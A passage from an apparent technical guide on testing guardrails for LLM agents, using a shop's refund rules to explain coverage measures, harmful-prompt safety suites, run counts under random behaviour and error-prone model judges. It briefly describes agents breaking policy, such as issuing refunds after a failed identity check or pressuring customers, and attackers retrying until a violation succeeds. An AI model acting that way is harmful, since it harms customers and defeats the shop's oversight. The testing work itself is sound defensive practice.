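Tool coverage is the easiest measure to calculate. If the shop's agent can look up an order, check an identity, issue a refund and hand the customer to a person, one conversation that uses all four tools gives 100% coverage. But that conversation could involve only a $20 refund and leave the approval rule untested.

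Boundary coverage measures whether tests have used extreme values of each tool's parameters. If the refund tool accepts amounts from $0.01 to $10,000, the tests should include amounts at or near those limits. These values don't include the $200 limit, which comes from the shop's policy rather than the tool's description. A tester could add $200 by hand, and it would be the most useful of these values for testing a refund guardrail.

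A decision path is the sequence of actions and tools in a trace, such as "identity check, order lookup, refund, reply". It leaves out the arguments and results, so a session in which the identity check fails and the agent issues the refund anyway has the same path as a correct session.

Nobody knows how many paths an agent could take, so Bhardwaj borrows a formula from ecology called Chao1. Ecologists use it to estimate how many species live in an area, including those they haven't seen, from the number they have seen only once or twice:

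estimated paths = d + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

Here d is the number of distinct paths seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once, and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Suppose the shop's tests produce 12 distinct paths, six of them once and three twice. The estimate is 12 + 36 ÷ 6 = 18, and coverage is 12 out of 18, or 67%.

If the next test takes a new path, there are 13 distinct paths, seven of them seen once. The estimate rises to 13 + 49 ÷ 6, or about 21.2, and coverage falls to 61%. If the test instead repeats one of the six paths seen once, the estimate drops to about 15.1 and coverage rises to 79%. It makes sense for a new path to lower estimated coverage, because it suggests that others remain, but a percentage that falls when the team discovers something is awkward as a target. Bhardwaj acknowledges that coverage can fall and argues that the effect disappears as the number of observed paths grows.

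The formula also gives no answer when no path has appeared exactly twice. It suits observations that resemble a random sample, and hand-written test suites rarely do. For example, forty near-identical refund requests would repeat a few paths many times, so the formula would estimate that almost no paths remained unseen. For an agent that follows an explicit flow diagram, Bhardwaj suggests instead listing every path up to a maximum length, which gives a fixed denominator.

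State coverage depends even more on the tester's choices. A state combines the agent's position in its workflow, the values it has stored and its recent conversation. Free text makes the number of states effectively infinite, so the tester groups them into a limited set of types. The formula then converts the number of types seen into a score, which rises more slowly as that number grows. Bhardwaj recommends setting the formula's λ to the number of types the tester expects the agent to have. With 50 types seen, the score is 86% if λ is 25, 63% if λ is 50, and 39% if λ is 100.

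Even with a well-chosen λ, a suite that reaches exactly the expected number of types scores 63%, and no suite can reach 100%. If the shop used the eight rows of the refund table as its types, it would do better to report the share of rows tested.

None of the five measures counts policy rules. AgentAssay can check a run against rules in a written contract, but a run can pass simply because the rules never applied to it. Rabanser and colleagues' compliance score, the share of tasks in which a model judge found no violation, has the same limitation.

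### Behaviour within and between agents

FLARE, the tool that writes specifications for applications with several cooperating agents, uses a language model to build its denominators as well. Hui and colleagues define two:

coverage within agents = listed behaviours seen ÷ all listed behaviours

coverage between agents = permitted orders of turns seen ÷ all permitted orders

In one of their examples, an application makes short videos. A script writer works first, then a voice actor and a graphic designer, and finally a director assembles the video. If the developer fixes the order of turns, only one order is permitted, so coverage between agents can only be 0% or 100%. If the agents can speak freely, the voice actor and the designer may go in either order, so two orders are permitted.

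For behaviour within agents, the language model reads each agent's prompt and tool descriptions and lists the agent's tasks, treating different choices in the same situation as separate items. The list also includes three kinds of misbehaviour: saying nothing for three turns in a row, continuing pointlessly after the work is done, and straying from the assigned task. An application that never misbehaves in these ways can't reach 100%, so a lower score may partly reflect good behaviour.

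FLARE then uses coverage-guided fuzzing, which searches for tests that raise coverage. It starts with task descriptions generated by a language model. It varies the application's setup by changing the randomness of one agent's replies, switching that agent to another model, or, where agents speak freely, rearranging their initial order. It keeps the task the same because a new task might need a new specification. A language model reads the logs and decides which listed items occurred. If a change produces a new behaviour or order, FLARE becomes more likely to reuse that starting point and that kind of change.

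Hui and colleagues tested FLARE on 16 applications built with AutoGen and compared it with three existing fuzzers. LLM-Fuzzer, which came from research on attacks against language models, rewrites the user's request. PythonFuzz randomly changes the input byte by byte, and Frelatage generates structured inputs for Python programs. FLARE reached 96.9% coverage between agents, and the best of the others reached 87.4%. Coverage within agents was much closer, at 91.4% for FLARE and 90.1% for LLM-Fuzzer. Both reached 100% when the three kinds of misbehaviour were left out. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of the agents, many of which have a single task. The applications had between 80 and 550 lines of code, so the high percentages are weak evidence about coverage on systems the size of OpenClaw.

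FLARE also reported 61 failures, five of them crashes. In one of the others, an agent analysed property in Milan although its instructions specified Rome. The other tools found only crashes, between two and six of them, but they could not recognise errors like the Milan one, so FLARE's advantage in this comparison comes at least partly from its better oracle.

FLARE's coverage figures also depend on the language model it uses. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro, coverage between agents fell from 96.9% to 90.6%, and coverage within agents fell from 91.4% to 81.6%. Ordinary statement and branch coverage rose slightly, so the tests were exercising at least as much code as before. The drop probably occurred because Gemini wrote a different list of behaviours or matched the logs to it more strictly. FLARE coverage figures obtained with different models are therefore not directly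 comparable.

### Concepts inside the model

*RACC* measures how widely a set of harmful test prompts exercises a language model's internal representation of safety-related ideas, and it does not cover complete agents. As a model reads a prompt, each layer converts the text into a long list of numbers. The method records these numbers in the middle layers for a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, drawn evenly from different categories of harm. It then uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which the numbers vary most, and keeps 64 of them. The paper treats each direction as a safety concept.

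A test prompt x activates concept j by the amount

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the model's list of numbers for the prompt, μ is the average over the calibration set, and vⱼ is the direction. In words, the formula measures how far the prompt lies from the average in that direction. Six criteria then count what a set of prompts has reached:

| What a prompt has to do | Number of items to cover |
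|---|---|
| activate a concept above a threshold | 64 concepts |
| have a concept among its two strongest | 64 concepts |
| activate a concept within a particular band of strength | 640 bands, ten per concept |
| fall within a cluster of similar activations | 32 clusters |
| activate two particular concepts together | 2,016 pairs |
| belong to a cluster but lie far from its centre | 32 clusters |

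The fifth criterion resembles pairwise coverage but is weaker, because it requires only the combination in which both concepts are active.

A test suite can easily grow without improving if a language model keeps rephrasing the same prompts, so the researchers checked whether such additions inflate the score. They started with a set of harmful prompts and added either new harmful prompts, rephrasings of existing ones, or harmless prompts. The next table gives the average increase for three models of about seven billion parameters each, on two collections of prompts. The neuron score combines five older criteria that count or summarise neuron activity.

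| Prompts added | Concept score, SorryBench | Concept score, ORBench | Neuron score, SorryBench | Neuron score, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful prompts | 5.8% | 11.0% | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Rephrased prompts | 1.7% | 6.7% | 7.8% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 2.7% | 21.6% | 43.3% |

Harmless prompts raised the neuron score most, which makes it useless for judging a safety test suite. The concept score put the three groups in a sensible order on both collections. However, rephrased prompts still raised it 30% as much as new prompts did on SorryBench and 61% as much on ORBench, so a team could raise its score somewhat by rephrasing prompts it already has. One criterion, the share of concepts that were among some prompt's two strongest, failed the check because rephrased prompts raised it by 15.4% on ORBench, slightly more than new prompts did.

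In another experiment, the researchers built the calibration set from only two categories of harm, then compared test prompts from those categories with prompts from two others. The combined concept score was 25% lower for prompts from the other two categories. The score therefore responds to subject matter, but the drop is too small for a company to rely on a high score as evidence that its tests cover the harms it cares about. The directions also have no names, so a tester can't identify the missing subject from a low score.

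### Which measures bear on guardrail rules?

The measures need different kinds of access, and only some of them have a denominator that a tester can know in advance.

| What the measure counts | Access needed | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Lines, branches and mutants in model-dependent code | source code and runnable tests | known once a program has identified the code |
| Tools, parameter boundaries and supported models | traces, tool descriptions and a list of models | known |
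| Decision paths | traces | usually estimated from the paths already seen |
| States | traces and a way to group states | none; a chosen constant takes its place |
| Behaviours and orders of turns | source code, prompts and logs | a list written by a language model |
| Safety concepts | the model's internal activity and a calibration set | fixed by the choice of directions, bands and clusters |

Coverage of model-dependent code is the most relevant to a guardrail. It can show that no test ran the comparison with $200 or the branch that rejects a call. This works only if the shop writes its rules in the same language as the harness. If the rules are in Cedar, a Python coverage tool measures the code that calls the Cedar engine but not the rules themselves.

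Tool coverage can quickly reveal a serious gap, because a suite that never calls the refund tool can't have tested any rule about refunds. FLARE may list a rule as separate behaviours if the agent's prompt states it as a choice, such as paying small refunds directly and asking a manager about large ones. The concept criteria don't apply to exact rules. They might help test a guardrail that is itself a language model, if the shop can inspect its internal activity, but the experiments used general chat models, not guardrail classifiers.

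None of these studies reports what share of a real agent's policy rules its tests exercised. The shop can calculate that figure for R2 and R3 from its own traces if the log records the amount, approval and identity status for every attempted refund. It can then match each attempt to a row of the truth table and count the rows that appear.

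## How many runs does each case need when behaviour is random?

One correct result is enough to verify a row of the refund table when the guardrail is ordinary code, but it is much weaker evidence when a language model makes the decision. Suppose the shop runs one conversation to test the rule against pressuring customers, and the agent behaves well. An agent that breaks the rule in 30% of such conversations would pass that test 70% of the time. The test covers the obligation, but the shop still knows very little about how often the agent follows the rule.

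### Where the variation comes from

The agent, a model-based guardrail and a model used as the oracle can each behave differently when a team repeats a test.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 agent setups ten times each on 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. The gap between a setup's best and worst result ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even though nothing changed between repetitions. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next word, did not remove the variation, partly because of rounding differences in the hardware.

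Averages also don't show how unreliable an agent is on a given task. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. The last figure is the relevant one for a safety rule, because the agent has to comply every time. An agent that complies in 99% of sessions has only a 37% chance of completing 100 sessions without a violation.

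A guardrail that asks a language model for a verdict can vary for the same reasons. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) studied a similar decision, whether a chat model refuses a harmful request. He sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models, 20 times each, with different temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, the label (refused, partly complied or complied) changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts. Even at temperature zero, it changed for 5% to 12%. Most of the highly unstable prompts asked for copyrighted text, where the line between acceptable and harmful is unclear. A guardrail model probably also varies most on borderline cases, the cases a tester most wants to include.

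Some of these changes came from the judge that labelled the responses. For one model, Larsen attributes at least nine of the 81 changes at temperature zero to the judge alone. When two judges labelled the same responses, they agreed on 89% of them.

A team can measure how much the judge, the guardrail and the agent each vary by testing one while holding the others fixed. It can give the judge one saved trace 20 times, send the guardrail one saved conversation 20 times, or run the agent 20 times and check the results with deterministic code.

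A deterministic rule engine doesn't vary in this way when its inputs are fixed. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) extends this to much of the harness by replacing the model with prepared replies, like the scripted calls described earlier. A program then checks the recorded trace. The shop can test its eight rows and six updates this way with one run each, 14 in total, and repeat runs only for obligations that depend on what a model does.

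### Deriving the number of runs

Suppose an agent violates a rule with probability p each time a certain situation arises, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a violation is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The shop wants to claim that p is below 5%. If p were exactly 5%, a single clean run would have a probability of 0.95, and two clean runs 0.95², or about 0.90. The shop needs enough runs that an agent this bad would rarely get through them all. For 95% confidence, "rarely" means at most 5% of the time:

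0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4

The shop therefore needs 59 runs without a violation. An agent with a higher violation rate would be even less likely to pass.

A good agent can still fail by chance. An agent that violates the rule in 1% of runs is well within the 5% limit, but it has a 45% chance of at least one violation in 59 runs. The shop can plan for this by deciding beforehand to allow one violation, which raises the number of runs to 93. It can't switch to that plan after seeing a violation in the first 59 runs, because that would give a bad agent a second chance to pass.

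### Thirty obligations at once

Suppose that 30 obligations depend on the model, and the shop runs each one 59 times. If the agent's true violation rate were exactly 5% on all of them, each obligation would have a 4.8% chance of a clean result. There would be about a 77% chance that at least one came out clean and so led to a false claim.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of claims. Each obligation then gets 0.05 ÷ 30, or about 0.17%:

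0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05 ÷ 30, so n ≥ 124.7

That means 125 clean runs for each obligation, or 3,750 in all. The shop can then state with 95% confidence that all 30 bounds hold simultaneously.

| Violation rate to rule out | Runs for one obligation | Runs for each of 30 | Total for 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 61 | 1,830 |
| 5% | 59 | 125 | 3,750 |
| 1% | 299 | 637 | 19,110 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,394 | 191,820 |

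The cost depends heavily on the agent. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on an expensive model costs $5 to $15, so 3,750 runs would cost about $19,000 to $56,000. His own experiments used short tasks and cost about three cents a run, or $112 for the same number. At either price, the bottom row of the table is a good reason to enforce a rule in code where possible. A shop is unlikely to accept that one in twenty unverified refunds might go through, and showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes almost 3,000 runs without a violation for a single obligation.

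Bhardwaj recommends a refinement, the Holm-Bonferroni method, which applies the strictest threshold to the strongest result and relaxes it for each weaker result. If the shop planned its runs around this method and saw no violations, it could prove the same 30 bounds with 3,221 runs instead of 3,750. But a violation of one obligation could then invalidate the claims about others that had fewer runs.

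### When runs are not independent

The formula assumes that each run is a fresh draw with the same violation rate. Bhardwaj lists ways this assumption can fail. A model provider may cache its reply to an identical request, so 59 runs could amount to one run and 58 copies of it. The provider may also update the model partway through, so the early runs describe a different agent from the later ones. If the test environment isn't reset, one run can also affect the next, for example when an order already carries a refund from the previous run.

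Only the runs for the same obligation need to be independent of each other. The Bonferroni correction remains valid even if results for different obligations are related, for example because one weakness in the prompt affects several rules.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

An ordinary test either passes or fails. AgentAssay, the framework whose coverage measures appeared earlier, adds a verdict for cases where the evidence is too thin. From the observed pass rate, it calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true pass rate, and compares it with a required minimum:

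- **pass** if the whole interval is at or above the minimum
- **fail** if the whole interval is below it
- **inconclusive** if the interval contains the minimum

Suppose the minimum pass rate is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs. After 50 runs the interval is about 79% to 96%, and after 100 it is 83% to 94%. Both intervals include 85%, so the results are inconclusive. After 200 runs the lower end rises just above 85%, and the verdict is a pass.

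AgentAssay uses the Wilson interval. When every run passes, its lower end is

n ÷ (n + 3.84)

With 59 clean runs, the lower end of the interval is 93.9%, so the verdict is still inconclusive for a minimum of 95%. The shop would need 73 clean runs. The two calculations differ mainly because the interval allows for errors in both directions, while the figure of 59 accounts only for violations being too frequent. Either method is acceptable if the team chooses it before seeing the results.

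The inconclusive verdict stops a team from treating a short test with no failures as proof. Bhardwaj's release process sends these cases to a person instead of blocking the release automatically.

### Stopping early

A team that recalculates the interval after every run and stops as soon as the result is a "pass" is more likely to pass a bad agent by chance. Sequential testing avoids this with stopping rules that account for repeated checks. AgentAssay uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test.

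The tester names an acceptable violation rate and an unacceptable one, then keeps a running score. After each run, the score changes by the logarithm of how much more likely the result would be from the unacceptable agent. If the shop chooses 1% and 5%, the steps are:

- no violation: ln(0.95 ÷ 0.99) = −0.041
- violation: ln(0.05 ÷ 0.01) = +1.609

With a 5% risk of error in each direction, the shop accepts the agent when the score falls to −2.94 and rejects it when the score reaches +2.94. An agent with no violations passes after 72 runs, compared with 59 in the fixed plan. An agent with one violation needs 111 clean runs to pass, or 112 runs in total. Two violations in the first eight runs lead to rejection. If an agent breaks the rule 20% of the time, the test takes 12 or 13 runs on average. For a strict safety limit, then, sequential testing mainly saves runs on agents that break the rule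 often.

Bhardwaj reports larger savings. A fixed test used 100 runs, while the sequential test stopped after 22, which cut the cost by 77.6%. The saving was nearly identical for shopping, customer support and programming tasks. But he planted no faults and every run passed, so the experiment shows how quickly the method accepts a healthy agent, not how well it catches a broken one.

The two tests also differ in the violation rates they can rule out. With 95% confidence, 100 clean runs rule out a rate above 3%, while 22 rule out only a rate above about 13%. His suggested limit of 30 runs per scenario for routine checks is also too low to establish the shop's 5% bound.

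AgentAssay can also compare features of traces, such as which tools the agent used and how long its output was. It reports a detection power of 86% for this method, but experiments with planted faults are still to come, so nobody can yet tell real changes from false alarms. The work is one author's technical report, and at least one of its calculations looks wrong. A worked example gives 109 runs where the formula it cites gives 190. The sequential method is well established, so a team can use it without relying on these results.

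### Repeating one message or trying many

The 59 runs could all use the same customer message, or each could use a different one. These plans answer different questions.

Suppose customers ask for a refund in 100 equally common ways. The agent always breaks the rule for ten of them and never for the other 90, so its overall violation rate is 10%. A tester who picks one message at random and repeats it 59 times has a 90% chance of seeing no violations. The resulting bound on the violation rate holds for that message but not for the whole case. If the tester picks a new message at random for each run, the chance of 59 clean runs is only 0.2%.

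Using 12 messages five times each gives 60 runs, but here they would provide no more information than 12 runs, because repeating a message never changes the result. The chance of missing the problem would be 28%. Using each message once is best for a bound on the whole case. Repeating a message that caused a violation is useful afterwards, to find out whether it does so every time.

Rabanser and colleagues measure the two properties separately. Their consistency score for a task is

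(2 × success rate − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in nine out of ten identical runs scores 0.64 for consistency, while one that fails all ten scores a perfect 1 because its results never vary. The measure of sensitivity to wording is the success rate on rephrased instructions divided by the rate on the originals, capped at 1. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Larsen recommends as few as one to three samples per prompt at low temperatures. That advice is for finding a model's usual response, for which three samples are often enough. Three samples can't establish a low violation rate, because an agent that breaks a rule 10% of the time will complete three runs without a violation 73% of the time.

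The bound also applies only to messages like those in the sample. The shop's results describe ordinary customers if it uses messages from last month's customers, or simulated customers if a language model writes the messages. An attacker chooses messages deliberately and can try repeatedly. Even at a constant violation rate of 5%, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

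### When the judge makes mistakes

So far, the oracle has always been right. Suppose instead that the shop uses a language model to judge whether the agent pressured a customer. The judge misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant runs. If the true violation rate is r, the share of runs it flags is

0.90 × r + 0.02 × (1 − r) = 0.02 + 0.88 × r

| True violation rate | Share flagged |
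|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 6.4% |
| 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 30% | 28.4% |

The judge makes a good agent look worse than it is and a very bad one look better. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that any imperfect judge generally distorts results in this way. When violations are rare, most of the judge's flags are false. If the true violation rate is 1%, the judge would flag about 29 of 1,000 runs, 20 of them by mistake.

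If the judge's error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 reverses the distortion. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for failure rates:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (share of violations caught − false-flag rate)

For the shop's judge, a flagged share of 6.4% becomes a corrected rate of (0.064 − 0.02) ÷ 0.88, or 5%. The flagged share can fall below 2% by chance, which would make the corrected rate negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the rate to zero in such cases. It used a language model to decide whether items from different peer reviews were similar. The model caught 87.1% of similar pairs and wrongly marked 3.2% of the others as similar, so the error rates assumed here are realistic.

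The correction works badly with a weak judge. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If a judge catches 60% of violations but also flags 40% of compliant runs, the denominator is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and a one-percentage-point error in the share of runs flagged becomes a five-point error in the estimated violation rate.

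False flags also complicate the run counts. A perfectly compliant agent would have only a 30% chance of completing 59 runs without a flag, and 3,750 runs would produce about 75 false flags. The shop can have a person read every flagged run, which is manageable at that number.

Missed violations are harder to deal with because nobody looks at the runs the judge passed. A violation rate of 5% would appear as 0.90 × 5%, or 4.5%, so the shop has to rule out 4.5%:

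0.955ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n = 66

For 30 obligations, the number of runs rises from 125 to 139 each, or 4,170 in all. This assumes the judge misses violations at random. If it never recognises a certain kind of pressure, such as an appeal to sympathy, more runs won't help. Averaging several answers from the judge, as Bhardwaj recommends, has the same limitation.

The miss rate is an estimate. If the shop tested the judge on ten known violations and it missed one, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 39%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes this uncertainty in the test. Its method combines a set of runs labelled by people with a much larger set labelled by the judge. It converts the limit on violations into a limit on flags, then subtracts a safety margin. For the shop's judge, the limit on flags before the margin is 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 6.4%. With 1,000 judged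 runs and a labelled set of 100 violations and 100 compliant runs, the flagged share would have to be below about 3.9%.

Most of that margin comes from uncertainty about the false-flag rate. With 1,000 labelled compliant runs instead of 100, the limit would rise to about 4.9%. The shop should therefore spend most of its labelling effort on compliant runs, which are also easier to find. Feng and colleagues show that a judge below a certain quality adds so much noise that the human labels alone give a stronger test. For a single obligation, reading the flagged runs by hand is probably cheaper than judging 1,000 runs.

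Both methods assume that the judge has the same error rate on the labelled runs as on the test runs. A judge that the shop checked only on blatant violations may do much worse on subtle ones.

### Two figures instead of one

A single coverage figure can't distinguish an obligation with one clean run from one with 125. The shop can report two:

exercised = obligations that at least one test exercised ÷ all obligations

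demonstrated = obligations for which the tests established the stated failure bound ÷ all obligations

For example:

| | Rule engine with fixed inputs | Live agent |
|---|---|---|
| All obligations | 14 | 30 |
| Exercised | 14 (100%) | 27 (90%) |
| Demonstrated | 14 (100%) | 18 (60%) |

For the rule engine, one correct result per obligation is enough, so the two figures are equal. For the live agent, the report should state the bound (below 5%), the confidence (95% for all the claims together), the number of runs and different messages, and how the shop checked the judge. It should also include a note on the nine obligations that tests exercised without establishing the bound, since an obligation with three clean runs differs greatly from one with 20 violations in 125 runs.

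A run should count only if the situation being tested arose. If the shop wants to test how a model-based guardrail handles coercive requests for refunds, and the agent proposes a refund in only one conversation out of ten, 59 usable runs will take about 590 conversations. The shop also has to count every usable run, including those whose results it would like to dismiss. If it corrects the agent's prompt after a violation, it has to restart the count from zero because the earlier clean runs tested the old version. The 14 rule-engine results remain valid because the engine has not changed.

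## Do test suites with higher coverage find more faults?

To test whether higher coverage finds more faults, researchers build many test suites with different coverage and count how many known faults each suite detects. They either plant these faults in a program or collect faults that developers have already fixed.

The refund rule is small enough to try this by hand. Suppose a programmer could make any one of six mistakes:

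- leave out the approval rule
- leave out the identity rule
- deny every refund over $200, even with approval
- require approval for refunds of any amount
- skip the identity check when a manager has approved the refund
- skip the identity check for refunds of $200 or less

The next table shows how many of the six mistakes each suite detects. The last column gives the average number detected by suites of the same size, drawn at random from the truth table without repeating a row.

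| Suite with full coverage by this measure | Tests | Mistakes detected | Random rows, same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition/decision coverage (100, 011) | 2 | 0 | 2.3 |
| MC/DC (101, 001, 111, 000) | 4 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Every row of the truth table | 8 | 6 | 6 |

The two condition/decision tests detect none of the six mistakes and the four MC/DC tests detect five, but four tests also try more cases than two. Random suites improve with size as well, from 2.3 mistakes detected with two tests to 4.0 with four. Larger suites tend to have higher coverage and to detect more faults, so coverage and fault detection would rise together even if coverage were useless for choosing tests. Researchers therefore compare suites of the same size. On that basis, MC/DC detects one more mistake than random choice, and condition/decision coverage detects 2.3 fewer.

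### Requirements coverage on aircraft software

Whalen and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on their three coverage measures for written requirements, in a study led by Matt Staats of the University of Minnesota. From weakest to strictest, the measures are requirements coverage, antecedent coverage (each rule's "if" part must come true) and unique first cause (UFC) coverage (each condition must show its effect).

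They used four systems from aircraft displays and flight guidance, and made 600 mutants of each. A model checker generated a suite for each measure. These suites contained many redundant tests, so the researchers randomly reduced each one 25 times, each time to a smaller suite with the same coverage. They matched each smaller suite with random tests that had about the same total number of steps, because matching only the number of tests could have left one set with much longer tests. They then drew 25 sets of 200 mutants for each system and ran every suite on every set.

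The table shows the average share of mutants detected on each system. Each "random" row gives the result for random suites matched in size to the row above it.

| Suite | DWM 1 | DWM 2 | Latctl Batch | Vertmax Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements coverage | 77.8% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 22.4% |
| Random | 78.7% | 1.6% | 49.8% | 26.6% |
| Antecedent coverage | 78.6% | 0.0% | 59.0% | 46.9% |
| Random | 78.7% | 1.3% | 62.1% | 42.5% |
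| UFC coverage | 88.0% | 5.4% | 85.2% | 81.5% |
| Random | 81.6% | 9.4% | 82.7% | 72.2% |

The UFC suites detected more mutants than the requirements and antecedent coverage suites on all four systems, and more than random tests on three. The requirements coverage suites detected fewer mutants than random tests on all four. According to the paper's text, so did the antecedent coverage suites, but in its averages they did better than random tests on Vertmax Batch.

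In the Vertmax Batch results, moving from antecedent to UFC coverage raised fault detection by 34.6 percentage points, but the UFC suites needed over ten times as many tests. Random suites of matching sizes improved by 29.7 points, so most of the gain probably came from running more tests. The detection rate of the UFC suites was 9.3 points higher than that of random suites of the same size.

The two weaker measures, requirements and antecedent coverage, did badly because the model checker chose the easiest test for each obligation, often with every input at its default value, as it had on the flight guidance system. On DWM 2, every test generated for requirements coverage was identical, so a single test achieved 100% coverage. A random test at least makes the system do something. The researchers expect that an engineer guided by these measures would write far better tests, but they wanted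 to know whether the coverage figure alone guarantees a good suite. For these two measures, it doesn't. The same problem could arise if a team asks a language model to add tests until a coverage tool reports 100%.

### Requirements that hide their conditions

Tests written for UFC coverage found fewer faults than random tests on DWM 2 because of how engineers had written the requirements. Many requirements compared a value with the sum of two others, each of which depended on a separate choice.

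A similar rule for the shop might limit a refund to a product allowance, which depends on whether the item is damaged, plus a customer allowance, which depends on whether the customer is a member. If the rule states the two choices separately, the tests only need to cover both outcomes of each choice. Two sessions are enough, one for a member with a damaged item and one for a non-member with an undamaged item. If the rule instead listed all four combinations with a total for each, it would mean the same, but UFC coverage would require more tests because they would have to show each condition's effect within a combination.

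Rajan, Heimdahl and Woodham met the same problem in *Assessing Requirements Quality Through Requirements Coverage* when they compared UFC coverage of the requirements with MC/DC of the system model. They generated suites for each measure on five avionics systems and measured their coverage on the other. The UFC suites fell 10% to 20% short of the achievable MC/DC on three systems and did very poorly on the other two. One of these two lacked many requirements, and the other had good requirements whose structure hid their conditions. The MC/DC suites came close to the achievable UFC coverage on four systems but reached only 30% of it on the fifth.

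Those results measure only coverage. In a separate experiment that counted faults, Whalen and colleagues found that MC/DC suites generally detected more than UFC suites, though the results were often close. This favours MC/DC when a tester can see the system's internal logic. A tester who can't see it can still use UFC coverage, which needs only the requirements.

### Access-control policies

Access control policies are closer to rule-based guardrails. Xu and colleagues generated requests to satisfy several coverage measures and ran them on XACML policies with planted faults. They call rule coverage "far from adequate" for revealing most defects. Tests for decision coverage and MC/DC did better than existing methods, and MC/DC gave a very high level of assurance.

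MC/DC may find more faults than rule coverage partly because it uses more tests. Its suite for one large policy was about three times as big. Size probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, because a random request to a large policy would seldom reach the exact case where one rule is wrong. Comparing the MC/DC suite with the same number of random requests would show how much of the advantage is not due to size.

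The results also depend on which faults are planted. In Martin and Xie's fault model, some mutants make a rule's condition always true. Such a mutant gives a wrong answer only when the condition should be false, and decision coverage requires a test of that case. A measure will look effective if the planted faults match the cases it requires tests for. The same experiment shows less about whether the measure helps find other faults, such as a wrong limit or an added exception for VIP customers.

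### Combinations of input values

Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, compared t-way coverage with other ways of scoring a suite without running it. They used eight open-source programs:

- five command-line tools (flex, grep, gzip, make and sed), with 715 planted faults
- BusyBox, Drupal and the Linux kernel, with 197 real faults that developers had confirmed and fixed

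They made four versions of each program's list of factors, containing 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the factors, which gave 32 scenarios. For each scenario they built suites of two to 50 tests, either at random or by a method that picks each new test to be as different as possible from the earlier ones. The abstract gives the total as 295,624 suites, but the paper's table of programs adds up to 270,424.

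R², calculated for each scenario, is the share of the variation in fault detection that a straight-line relationship with the coverage score can account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For 3-way coverage, R² averaged 0.59 with both ways of building suites. On random suites that used all the factors, it was 0.89 for flex and sed but only 0.25 for make. On the programs with real faults, it was 0.82 for Drupal, 0.81 for the Linux kernel and 0.59 for BusyBox, which had only nine faults.

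Coverage of triples predicted faults better than coverage of pairs or of larger combinations. According to Qin and colleagues, many suites soon cover almost every pair, so their scores are similar. There are so many combinations of four or more values to cover that the score becomes less sensitive.

They then ranked the best score from each of three families, where 1 is the best possible average rank:

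| Score | What it measures | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| t-way coverage | share of valid value combinations that the tests contain | 1.35 |
| Discrepancy | how evenly the tests spread over the possible inputs | 1.91 |
| Input-model mutation score | how many deliberate changes to the input restrictions the tests reveal | 2.24 |

A weighted score based on coverage of combinations of several sizes had a slightly higher R² than plain 3-way coverage, with averages of about 0.60. The paper still ranks plain coverage first in that family, partly because of a second measure of correlation. But its table for the second measure repeats the weighted score's R² values, apparently by mistake, which makes the ranking doubtful.

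The correlations probably overstate the value of coverage, because they combine suites of very different sizes. A suite of 50 tests will nearly always cover more triples and detect more faults than a suite of two. A score for how evenly the tests are spread may depend less on suite size, which could partly explain its lower rank.

The results for real faults are also limited by how the researchers defined detection. They recorded each fault as a set of value combinations and counted it as detected if a test contained at least one of them. Coverage and detection therefore both depend on which combinations the tests contain, so some correlation between them is unavoidable. The experiment also leaves out faults that depend on something outside the factor list, such as the wording of a customer's message.

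### The dispute over code coverage

The best-known evidence against using coverage as a target comes from conventional software. In 2014, Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and used mutants to measure each suite's effectiveness. Among suites with the same number of tests, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with effectiveness. Stricter kinds of code coverage predicted effectiveness no better than simple ones. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps developers find under-tested code but is a poor target for test quality.

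In 2020, Yiqun Chen and colleagues, including Holmes, criticised comparisons of suites sorted by size as unrealistic and proposed a way to account for size without fixing it in advance. Their objection is reasonable, because a team working towards a coverage goal normally writes as many tests as the goal requires rather than choosing the number first.

An equal-size comparison shows whether a measure picks better tests, while an unrestricted one shows whether pursuing the measure leads to better testing overall. On Vertmax Batch, UFC coverage beat random tests by 9.3 points in the equal-size comparison and beat antecedent coverage by 34.6 points in the unrestricted one. If each test is cheap, as with scripted calls to a guardrail, a team may care only about the larger gain. If each test is a full conversation that costs several dollars, the team should check that the measure beats random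 choice.

### When the specification contains the broken rule

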